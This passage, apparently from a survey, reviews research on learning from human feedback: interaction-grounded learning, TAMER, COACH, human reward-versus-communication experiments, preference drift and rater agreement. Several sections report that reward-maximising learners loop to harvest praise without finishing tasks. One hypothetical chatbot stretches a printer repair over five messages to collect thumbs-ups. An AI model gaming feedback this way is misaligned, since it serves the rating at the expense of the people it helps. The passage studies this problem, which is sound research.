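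Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first regret guarantee for this setting. They assume that the expected rewards of the K actions add up to less than K/2 in every context, and that the best action is good enough to stand out. To estimate rewards, they use a ramp that rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of a sharp threshold, because with a threshold a tiny error in the estimated probability can turn a reward of 0 into a 1. With exact probabilities, the ramp never overstates a reward and is correct for the best action, so the policy with the highest estimated reward is the best one. Regret grows roughly as (KT)^(2/3).

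In their version of the digit test, a correct guess earned a picture of the next digit up and a wrong guess a picture of the next digit down. A picture of a 5 therefore meant "right" after a 4 and "wrong" after a 6. Their better algorithm reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the sharp threshold. Each figure is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference isn't good evidence that the ramp helps in practice.

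### A reward at the end of several steps

A booking assistant may ask about dates and prices before it reserves a table, and the customer reacts only to the reservation. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such tasks in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*. They assume that the signal depends only on the context, the final state and the reward, not on the earlier steps or the last action.

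Some final states are dead ends where every action is equally good or bad. The signal then contains no information about which action the learner took, and the learner can't tell how bad the dead end is. The developer has to supply its value, for example 0 for a conversation that can end only in "I don't know".

The algorithm first learns how to reach each final state. It then acts at random in those states to learn what the feedback signals mean, and finally learns a policy from the decoded rewards. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) when there is only one step. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 instead of about 460.

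In a simulated task with three steps, the signal was the true reward in 70% of episodes and its opposite in the rest, depending on the context. The learner's average reward approached 0.7, out of a possible 0.729. In a second test, with about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. That test left out the step of learning to reach each final state, because the state was the whole conversation and a learner can hardly return to the same conversation repeatedly.

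### How well the tests represent people

In most of these experiments, a program produced the signal from the true reward, using a rule that satisfied the assumption being tested. The results show that the algorithms can find a hidden reward when the assumption holds, but not whether people's reactions satisfy it.

The booking test is less realistic than it looks, because a language model wrote the customers' reactions after being told whether the customer was satisfied. The decoder only had to recover that information from the text. A real customer might thank the assistant out of politeness, or not notice that it had booked the wrong day. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user in a 2024 test with chatbot answers.

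Real reactions probably depend on both the person and the action. An impatient user may sigh at every long answer, including the good ones, while a patient user doesn't. Maghakian and colleagues say the problem is intractable if signals can depend on both in any way, but they hope some restricted version can be solved. Their recommendation data came from real users whose satisfaction was unknown, so they had to use likes and dislikes as the measure.

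Some experiments on brain-computer interfaces did involve people with a known goal, and they avoid the label-swapping problem in a different way. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) demonstrates this method with a safe that opens with a four-digit code. The screen colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and the user presses a button to report the colour of the digit they have in mind. The buttons are unmarked, and only the user knows which ones mean yellow. For each possible digit, the program works out what every press would have meant. If the digit is wrong, the same button soon means yellow on one press and grey on another, so the program picks the digit for which each button keeps the same meaning. If 3 and 8 always had opposite colours, the presses would fit both digits, with the buttons' meanings reversed. The program can prevent this by changing which digits share a colour.

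*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) used task structure in a similar way with eight people. Each person watched a device move across a grid towards a target while the system recorded the brain's response to apparent mistakes. The system started with no information about the target or what that person's responses looked like, but the users had usable control from the beginning.

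Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, applied the consistency idea to something less clear-cut than a digit. They recorded 9,234 brain responses from 29 people who each kept a face in mind while looking at other faces. For any candidate face, their program tests how well the responses predict each picture's distance from that candidate, compared with the same responses in shuffled order. The program guesses the candidate with the best score. From a study with 53 people, they report that the faces it generated were indistinguishable from the targets. However, they ran the program on recordings made earlier, so no participant was responding to its guesses. They also replaced the pictures with computed ones at the same distances from a single target.

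## Laboratory experiments: what people mean by reward and punishment

When a trainer presses a button marked "reward", the learner doesn't have to infer whether the trainer is pleased, but its designer still has to decide how it should use the reward. Suppose an owner praises a dog for every step towards the house. If the praise is something to accumulate, the dog should collect as much of it as possible over time. If it is a judgment that the step was right, the dog should take whichever step would be judged best from where it stands. A learner built on the first interpretation needs a discount factor near 1, while one built on the second is a contextual bandit.

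### How TAMER learns from a trainer

Knox and Stone (2008) took the second reading in *TAMER*, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches a program act, for example a simulated robot in a maze, and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The method has three steps:

1. It spreads each key press over recent actions, because people take a moment to react. One version assumes a delay of between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, with every value equally likely. If the trainer presses a key 0.25 seconds after a new action began, 60% of the feedback goes to the previous action and 40% to the new one.
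2. It fits a model R̂(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in situation s. Recent feedback counts for more, because a trainer's standards may change during a session.
3. It chooses the action with the highest prediction, argmaxₐ R̂(s, a).

The third step ignores all feedback after the next action, so the discount factor is 0. If the robot's situation is the context, R̂(s, a) estimates f(x, a), and TAMER is a contextual-bandit learner, although it doesn't explore on purpose.

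In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), Knox and Stone argue that a trainer who weighs long-term effects can label behaviour as good or bad directly. For example, a trainer can immediately reward a Tetris move that clears no lines but sets up the next block to clear two. The learner can then ignore later feedback, which would be short-sighted if the trainer judged only immediate results. In an early test described in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), TAMER cleared about 66 lines by its third game of Tetris.

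### Why adding up praise can produce loops

Other researchers had also made their learners short-sighted, apparently without noticing the pattern. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) surveyed six earlier projects that used rewards from people, and found discount factors of 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99. Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Even the system that used 0.99 was short-sighted, because it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its value.

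Knox and Stone's explanation is that people are generous with rewards. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, about 70% of all feedback was positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same pattern in their own records of 46 people who had trained TAMER. All but one gave more positive than negative feedback, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

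When a trainer gives more reward than punishment, a learner that adds up rewards may never finish the task. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the goal earns 5 and ends the task. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per lap, so eleven laps earn 5.5. With a discount factor of 1, the robot can earn any amount by repeating these laps instead of reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

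Some discounting doesn't necessarily solve it. One step from the goal, the robot can finish and earn 1, or step back and forth for ever and earn

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

The loop is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.82. The trainer could offer a larger reward for reaching the goal, but at γ = 0.99 that reward would have to be about 25 times the reward for an ordinary step. The trainer could also punish each backward step by a full point, which would make this loop worthless. In a maze, though, the trainer would have to balance rewards and punishments around every possible loop. The problem disappears with γ = 0, because a forward step always gets a better rating than a backward one.

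### Knox and Stone's six experiments

To test this, Knox and Stone used two tasks. In the first, mountain car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. In the second, a robot has to find water in a 30-cell maze where the shortest route takes 19 steps. They recruited the maze trainers online. The numbers that follow exclude unusable sessions.

| Task | Trainers | Discount factor | Main result |
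|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, ends at the goal | 19, from earlier recordings | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Performance collapsed near 1 |
| Maze, ends at the goal | 42 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 | Success fell as the factor rose |
| Maze, goal leads back to the start | 107 | The same five values | Similar success at every value below 1 |
| Maze, with a learner that plans less thoroughly | 59 | 0.99 | Much less success than with thorough planning |
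| Mountain car, goal leads back to the start | The same 19 | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Better than the first version from 0.3 up, but still poor above 0.9 |
| Maze with a trap near the start | 59 | 0.99 | With thorough planning, more success when the goal led back to the start |

In the first experiment, the learner used reward models fitted to earlier TAMER sessions. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models gave the worst possible score, as did 18 of them at 0.99. This score means the car never reached the top before time ran out. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars at a factor of 1, and each went round in a circuit. The learner collected more predicted reward than it did when it succeeded, so it hadn't failed to maximise reward. However, the trainers had worked with a learner that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

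The maze experiments avoided this problem by having people train the learner live at the discount factor under test. The learner, VI-TAMER, used TAMER's model of the trainer but chose actions by predicted feedback plus discounted future feedback. It revised its plans for the whole maze about 40 times per step. In the version that ended at the goal, robots with a factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water five times than robots with a factor of 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 wasn't significant, but each group had only 7 to 10 trainers.

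After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total. Trainers did give less praise at the high discount factors. At a discount factor of 0, all trainers gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Some of this shift may have been a deliberate change of method, but a trainer also has more to punish when the robot wanders in circles.

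### When looking ahead worked

Looping can bring a robot more reward in these tasks partly because reaching the goal ends the rewards. In the third experiment, Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, and included the next trip's rewards in its total. With this change, a robot in the five-step example receives 1 per step if it keeps walking to the goal, and 0.25 per step if it steps back and forth.

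With this change, success was about equally common at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Knox and Stone first reported this result in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* and describe it as the first success in training a far-sighted learner with live human rewards.

Looking ahead also had an advantage over TAMER's method. Knox and Stone tested robots that had learned the route by blocking it just below the goal. Nine of the 19 trained at 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. When they instead placed the robots on ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the goal from every cell. A bandit learner can learn which way to turn in each cell, but it has no representation of where those turns lead, so if the best route changes, the trainer has to teach the new one step by step.

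This success depended on a maze small enough for thorough planning. In the fourth experiment, a learner that mostly planned around its current position took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that praise again slowed the learner. Unvisited cells started with a value of 0, so the cells where the robot had already received praise looked better than the unexplored ones on the way to the goal.

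The sixth experiment added a trap that returned the robot to the start. When the task ended at the goal or the trap, the weaker planner did better than the thorough one, probably because it was worse at finding loops. Knox and Stone recommend that current applications consider only immediate feedback, and that far-sighted learning be left to research until planning in large tasks improves.

### Reinforcement or communication

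Knox and Stone show that summing people's feedback can fail, but trainers might still have meant it as reward and given too much. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) offer a theory of what people intend. They argue that social feedback works best as information about an action's value, meaning the future reward the action leads to. In one of their examples, a toddler tries to open a box while her mother encourages her, and she keeps trying after her mother leaves. If encouragement were only a reward, she would have no reason to continue once it stopped. If feedback already includes an action's later benefits, a learner that adds later feedback to it counts those benefits twice.

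*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dog-training game to test what teachers expect. The game has nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice and right twice to reach a house, staying on the path and out of a four-tile garden. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and added experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

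They compare two kinds of learner. One maximises the discounted sum of feedback. The other treats each piece of feedback f as evidence about the policy π* that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

Suppose this learner assumes that exactly one of four directions is right, and that praise is nine times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one. One piece of praise raises the probability that a step was right from 25% to 75%, and a second raises it to 96%. More praise raises this probability further, but gives the learner no reason to go back and repeat the step.

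A teacher who expects the first learner has to prevent profitable loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. A teacher who expects the second can praise every correct step without worrying about loops. The two theories therefore make opposite predictions about whether loops will appear and persist. Testing these predictions requires a task with several steps, because both learners respond to praise in the same way when there is only one choice to make, such as which lever to press.

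### What the teachers did

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs each take one step. They responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. One possible loop goes along the path almost to the house and back to the start through the garden. People's responses to its six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog that wanted rewards would gain by repeating the loop.

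Of the 39 participants, 32 thought a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by three praises than get nothing. By a measure based partly on each person's own answers to such questions, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile.

A second group of 80 people used scales with either physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or verbal ones, such as scolding and praise. Loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one. People seem to have used even biscuits, the most obvious kind of reward, to comment on behavior.

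Participants did not all use reward and punishment in the same way. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step on the path, even one that led away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first. Such feedback is a problem for a bandit learner too. If forward and backward steps get the same praise, choosing the action with the highest rating won't get the dog to the house.

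Teachers might still remove the loops once a dog has learned the route. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed 37 people a single dog programmed to improve over several days, whatever feedback it received. After two perfect days it walked the six-step loop, and people's responses still added up to +0.67 on average. With 41 new participants and seven perfect days, the total fell to +0.19, which was not clearly different from zero.

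This decline is the best evidence in these experiments for the view that people use praise as an incentive, since a teacher who wanted to stop the dog from repeating a loop to collect praise would reduce the praise along it. But the decline was slow. Praise for the correct steps before the last one fell by about 0.05 per day and was still about 0.4 on the twelfth day. A dog also learns less from praise once it knows the route, so a teacher who uses praise to communicate might reduce it too. Under either interpretation, the response to the same step depended partly on how well the dog had been doing, which a fixed reward r(x, a) can't represent.

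The most direct test used learners that actually responded to feedback. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants trained one of six programs. Four of the programs maximised rewards, and two treated feedback as communication. The learner appeared as a dog in two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the third. Each of the ten training days ended after ten steps or when the learner reached its destination.

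All the programs generally learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as communication learned to finish the task reliably. The others often walked back and forth to collect praise. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that people reduced their rewards to stop this. In the first of the three experiments, programs that planned ahead, and so were better at exploiting such loops, received slightly more praise than those that learned by trial and error.

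The reward-maximising programs could learn the task. Simulated teachers who gave a large reward at the house and punished backward steps taught all six programs within the ten days. Human teachers could have given the same feedback, but they kept giving feedback that would have worked if the programs had treated it as communication.

### What this means for the bandit model

These results support treating feedback as a judgement of one action, as a contextual bandit model does. Ho and colleagues point out that their two learners agree when the discount factor is low enough, because the action with the highest immediate reward is then also the one the teacher marked as correct. A bandit learner can therefore do what the teacher wants without modelling feedback as communication.

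The same results count against adding up people's ratings as if they were ordinary rewards. Suppose a chatbot is helping someone fix a printer, and the user gives a thumbs-up for every useful message. A chatbot that maximises the total would spread the repair over five messages rather than explain it in one. If the user is judging each message separately, five thumbs-ups don't mean the longer conversation was five times as good.

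A verdict can also lead a short-sighted learner to act less short-sightedly. In the earlier example of an ambiguous question, a learner with a discount factor of 0 guessed instead of asking for clarification. If the user immediately sees that a clarifying question will help and gives it a thumbs-up, the same learner can learn to ask. The clarifying question still affects what happens later, but the user has included that effect in the rating.

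This works only if the person can foresee the consequences. The maze trainers could see the whole maze and had steered the robot to the water three times, and the dog trainers had a map of nine tiles. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or financial advice may not know for months whether it was good.

The participants were also told to teach, and most could expect a bonus if their pupil did well. A person who presses thumbs-down after a useless answer may only be annoyed and have no policy in mind for the chatbot to infer. Knox and Stone excluded maze trainers who gave feedback fewer than twice in 100 steps, so their results describe people who respond fairly often. They caution that different keys, instructions or tasks might have changed the results.

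The reward-maximising programs' failure in the dog game may also depend on the game's design. Reaching the house ended the day, just as reaching the water ended the task in the maze where far-sighted robots failed. If the dog had instead gone straight back to the start and could have earned more praise, some of those programs might have learned the whole route, even from teachers who were only trying to communicate.

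## Laboratory experiments: judgements that depend on the learner's past behaviour

The dog trainers in the previous section gave slightly less praise each day as their dog improved. They may have been responding to its progress or just tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations by having three groups of people judge the same step after seeing different behaviour.

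### Three groups judge one step

People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The experimenters told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. The dog then made three trips from the same starting point. On the first two, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third trip every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received.

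After each step, participants responded on a scale from shocks to treats, as in the earlier dog experiments, here running from −50 to 50 with 0 for doing nothing. These are the responses to the first step of the third trip:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Wilcoxon test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
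| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The groups differed significantly (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the group with the bad dog differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but each group probably had roughly 15 to 20, judging by the means, standard deviations and test statistics.

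Fatigue can't explain the difference, because everyone judged the step at the same point in training. The evidence that people praised the improving dog is weaker. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09. A median of 24 with a mean of 9.8 also implies that the less generous half of the group averaged −4 or lower.

### Why a fixed reward can't describe these judgements

The tile and the step were the same for everyone, so a fixed reward r(x, a) would give the step the same average rating in all three groups. Instead, the average feedback differed by up to 28 points. A learner that pooled equal numbers of responses from the three groups would estimate −6.4 and treat the step as slightly bad, even though it was progress for a dog that used to trample the green tiles.

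The dog's earlier behaviour is a kind of hidden context that the learner itself produces. As the learner improves, people's standards rise, so old ratings no longer describe how people would react now. Propensity weights don't correct this, because they adjust for how often the old system gave an answer, but not for how users would rate it once they were used to a better system.

### Feedback as advantage

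MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy π. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose.

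Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. The feedback then depends on what the learner nearly always does:

| Value of the action | Learner usually picks the worst | Learner usually picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 10 | +10 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 when a poor learner takes it and −5 when a good one does, so a learner that averages the two gets 0. Each column still ranks the actions correctly, because the same number is subtracted from every value in it. The ranking can go wrong when ratings from different periods are mixed. Suppose the learner tried the middle action only early on and recorded +5. It then discovers the best action, which earns +10 at first but close to 0 once the learner takes it regularly. When the average for the best action falls below +5, the learner goes back to the middle one.

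The average rating doesn't show whether the learner is improving either. Under this model, a learner that always picks the worst action and one that always picks the best both receive a rating of 0.

Animal trainers deliberately give feedback that depends on the animal's past behaviour. They reward a rough attempt at first, then stop rewarding it once the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm should be able to benefit from such methods.

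### COACH

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adapts a design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH, the human trainer replaces the critic. After each action, the learner changes the numbers θ that determine its policy by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s),

where f is the feedback and α sets the size of the change. This is the REINFORCE update from the section on comparisons, with f in place of the reward minus a baseline. REINFORCE has to calculate the baseline, whereas COACH assumes that the trainer has already subtracted it.

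COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback satisfies

E[f] = Q^π(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage is the case where v = V^π. The choice of v makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and a push that favours every action equally cancels out. To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy. Real trainers have to estimate it by watching.

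MacGlashan and colleagues used a simulated grid to compare COACH with TAMER, which predicts the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up discounted rewards. When a program supplied exact advantages as feedback, COACH reached the goal most reliably, while TAMER never improved in 29% of its runs and Q-learning still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of its runs. When the feedback instead marked each action as right or wrong, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning fell into the loops described in the previous section. COACH was a bandit learner in these tests because each piece of feedback changed only the probabilities for the latest choice.

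One of the researchers used a games controller to train a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. One of these was to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER lost some of its ball training while learning about the cylinder.

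A further test shows how praise can make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught the robot to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for this it moved forward. If TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down, eventually below the prediction for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

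TAMER's other failure had more to do with timing. The trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, then gave one large reward for the whole approach. COACH keeps a fading record of past choices, and for large rewards a choice kept more than 99% of its weight after one second. TAMER spread feedback only over choices made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The robot test also had a single trainer, who helped design COACH and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved.

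COACH is less dependable with other kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that it ignores the discount factor. In their example, one path earns a total reward of about 14 over several steps and another earns 10 immediately. COACH takes the slow path even when the discount factor is below 0.6, which makes the quick one better. Their variant, E-COACH, gives later feedback less weight, and they prove that it converges under reward, right-or-wrong and advantage feedback. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that correct actions can go on earning rewards forever, so it doesn't rule out loops in a task that ends at the goal.

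### How well the advantage fits the data

The advantage correctly predicts praise for the dog that had been bad and punishment for the dog that had been good. But the detour has an advantage of 0 for a dog that always takes it, and the people who saw this dog take it again gave an average of −18.3, the lowest of the three groups. The model also predicts no praise for a dog that always does the right thing, but in the longer dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues, people were still praising correct steps on the twelfth day.

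People may judge the dog against a mix of what it usually does and what it ought to do. With action values of 0, 5 and 10, suppose the standard is three quarters of the usual action's value plus one quarter of the best action's value. The middle action then gets +2.5 after bad behaviour, −1.25 after middling behaviour and −5 after good behaviour, and these signs match the feedback people gave in all three groups. The middling dog may instead have annoyed people by ignoring their feedback on the same step twice. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

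COACH could still work if people use a mixed standard. The best possible value in a situation doesn't depend on which action the learner takes, so it can be part of v(s) and cancel out. This requires people to be equally strict about every action in the situation, but the experiment measured their response to only one action.

### When people are still learning what they like

Feedback can also shift because people are finding out what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, use the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. In each round, the person requests an arrangement based on how much they liked earlier ones. The robot sees the request but not how much the person liked any of the arrangements, and may choose a different arrangement from the one requested. The person then experiences the result.

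If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can simply choose the option requested most often. Suppose there are two options, one worth 0.5 more than the other, and the person requests the better one 80% of the time. The total expected loss is then at most 2.5 by Chan and colleagues' bound, however long the process continues.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Someone who has one bad experience with the better arrangement may stop requesting it. The robot then keeps choosing the other one, and the person never finds out that the first was better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far. The robot has to keep trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise choose the one requested most often.

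They also simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds, where each choice gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much a robot's help changed the total reward, compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot models this learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
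| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The person who switched after every failure gained the most from a well-designed robot, although switching this way is a poor way to learn alone. Each new request from this person shows whether the last option succeeded, so the robot can in effect see the rewards. A robot with the wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. Help designed for Thompson sampling left the person in the first row 2.18 worse off.

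All these people were simulated, but *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) paired real people with AI agents on bandit tasks. It found that an agent's own score didn't reliably predict how well the pair did. An agent slightly better than its partner could improve that person's results a lot, while an equally good one could make them much worse.

### Drift in judgements of language models

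People who judge language models can also be unsure what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants changed their grading criteria while grading a model's outputs. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model could do. Another participant had wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun, but after seeing several responses decided that most was enough.

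Repeated exposure can change people's judgements too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed users for a month. Some talked to a model that sought a personal relationship and others to one that avoided it. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking model more engaging by 11 percentage points, but its appeal declined with continued use. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model later.

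Using AI can also change the preferences people express in later feedback. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made that choice immediately, so the effect might fade. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting later judgements as well, because people often learn only afterwards whether advice worked.

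Some judgements change even when there is no learner to react to. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. For people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, models fitted to earlier answers became less accurate over time at predicting later ones.

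Some of these participants seemed to settle on simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. A learner should follow the later answers if a participant has changed their mind, but average all the answers if the variation is noise. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show why a preference changed.

### What a bandit learner can do

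The simplest response to drift is to give recent ratings more weight. If each rating counts 10% less than the one after it, the estimate is never more precise than an average of about 19 equally weighted ratings. With the spread of responses in the dog experiment, the estimate's typical error would be about 5 points on the scale from −50 to 50, however many ratings the learner had.

Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER should be able to learn from advantage feedback if it adapts fast enough as the feedback changes, because the best action still has the highest advantage at any moment, but TAMER had difficulty with this feedback in their simulations. Giving recent feedback more weight also doesn't correct the estimate for an action that the learner has stopped trying. In the example with values of 0, 5 and 10, the middle action keeps its outdated +5 until the learner tries it again, so the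 learner has to keep exploring.

Another option is to measure how far people's standards have moved. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, along with an unchanged control idea. For each person, the researchers subtracted the change in the control's rating from the later ratings of the AI's ideas. If someone's average for the AI's ideas rose from 3.0 to 3.6 while the control rose from 3.0 to 3.4, only 0.2 of the increase would count as improvement.

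Side-by-side comparisons have a similar effect, because a change in standards or a generous mood cancels out when it affects both answers equally. They don't correct for a user who has tired of a chatbot's warm tone and marks down only the warm answer.

The context can also include a summary of the learner's recent behaviour, such as the average quality of its last ten answers. The learner could then predict praise for the detour after bad behaviour and punishment for the same detour after good behaviour. But its actions would affect its later contexts, and the usual regret guarantees don't account for that effect.

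## Annotation studies: how consistent ratings and comparisons are

A person may rate the same answer differently on two occasions, and two people may disagree about it. A bandit learner receives only the rating, so it can't distinguish a 2 out of 5 caused by a bad answer from one caused by a strict rater or a lapse of attention. More ratings help, but the number needed depends on how consistently people rate.

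### Measuring agreement

Researchers often measure consistency with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the same judgements fell on the items at random. Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

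In one of Krippendorff's examples, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so two labels drawn at random would differ only 44.2% of the time. Meg's and Owen's labels differ 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. For ratings, analysts usually square the differences, so a 1 and a 5 count as 16 times the disagreement between a 4 and a 5.

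By convention, analysts want an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. A learner that averages several ratings of the same answer can manage with less. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

With an alpha of 0.23, it takes about 14 ratings of an answer to reach 0.8. But alpha doesn't detect errors that all raters share. If they all overrate long answers, they agree more, and alpha goes up.

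### A test with 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether people give more reliable feedback by rating translations or by comparing them. The study followed a failed attempt to learn from eBay users' star ratings. The researchers used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks, choosing pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. In another task, 14 students compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to check whether each person's answers were consistent.

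| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Same rater, asked twice | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | – | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | – | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Ratings and comparisons produced almost the same agreement between people. Standardising each rater's scores (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation) raised agreement (alpha) to 0.28, so some raters seem to have favoured one part of the scale. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. People who compared translations agreed with themselves more often than people who rated them, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

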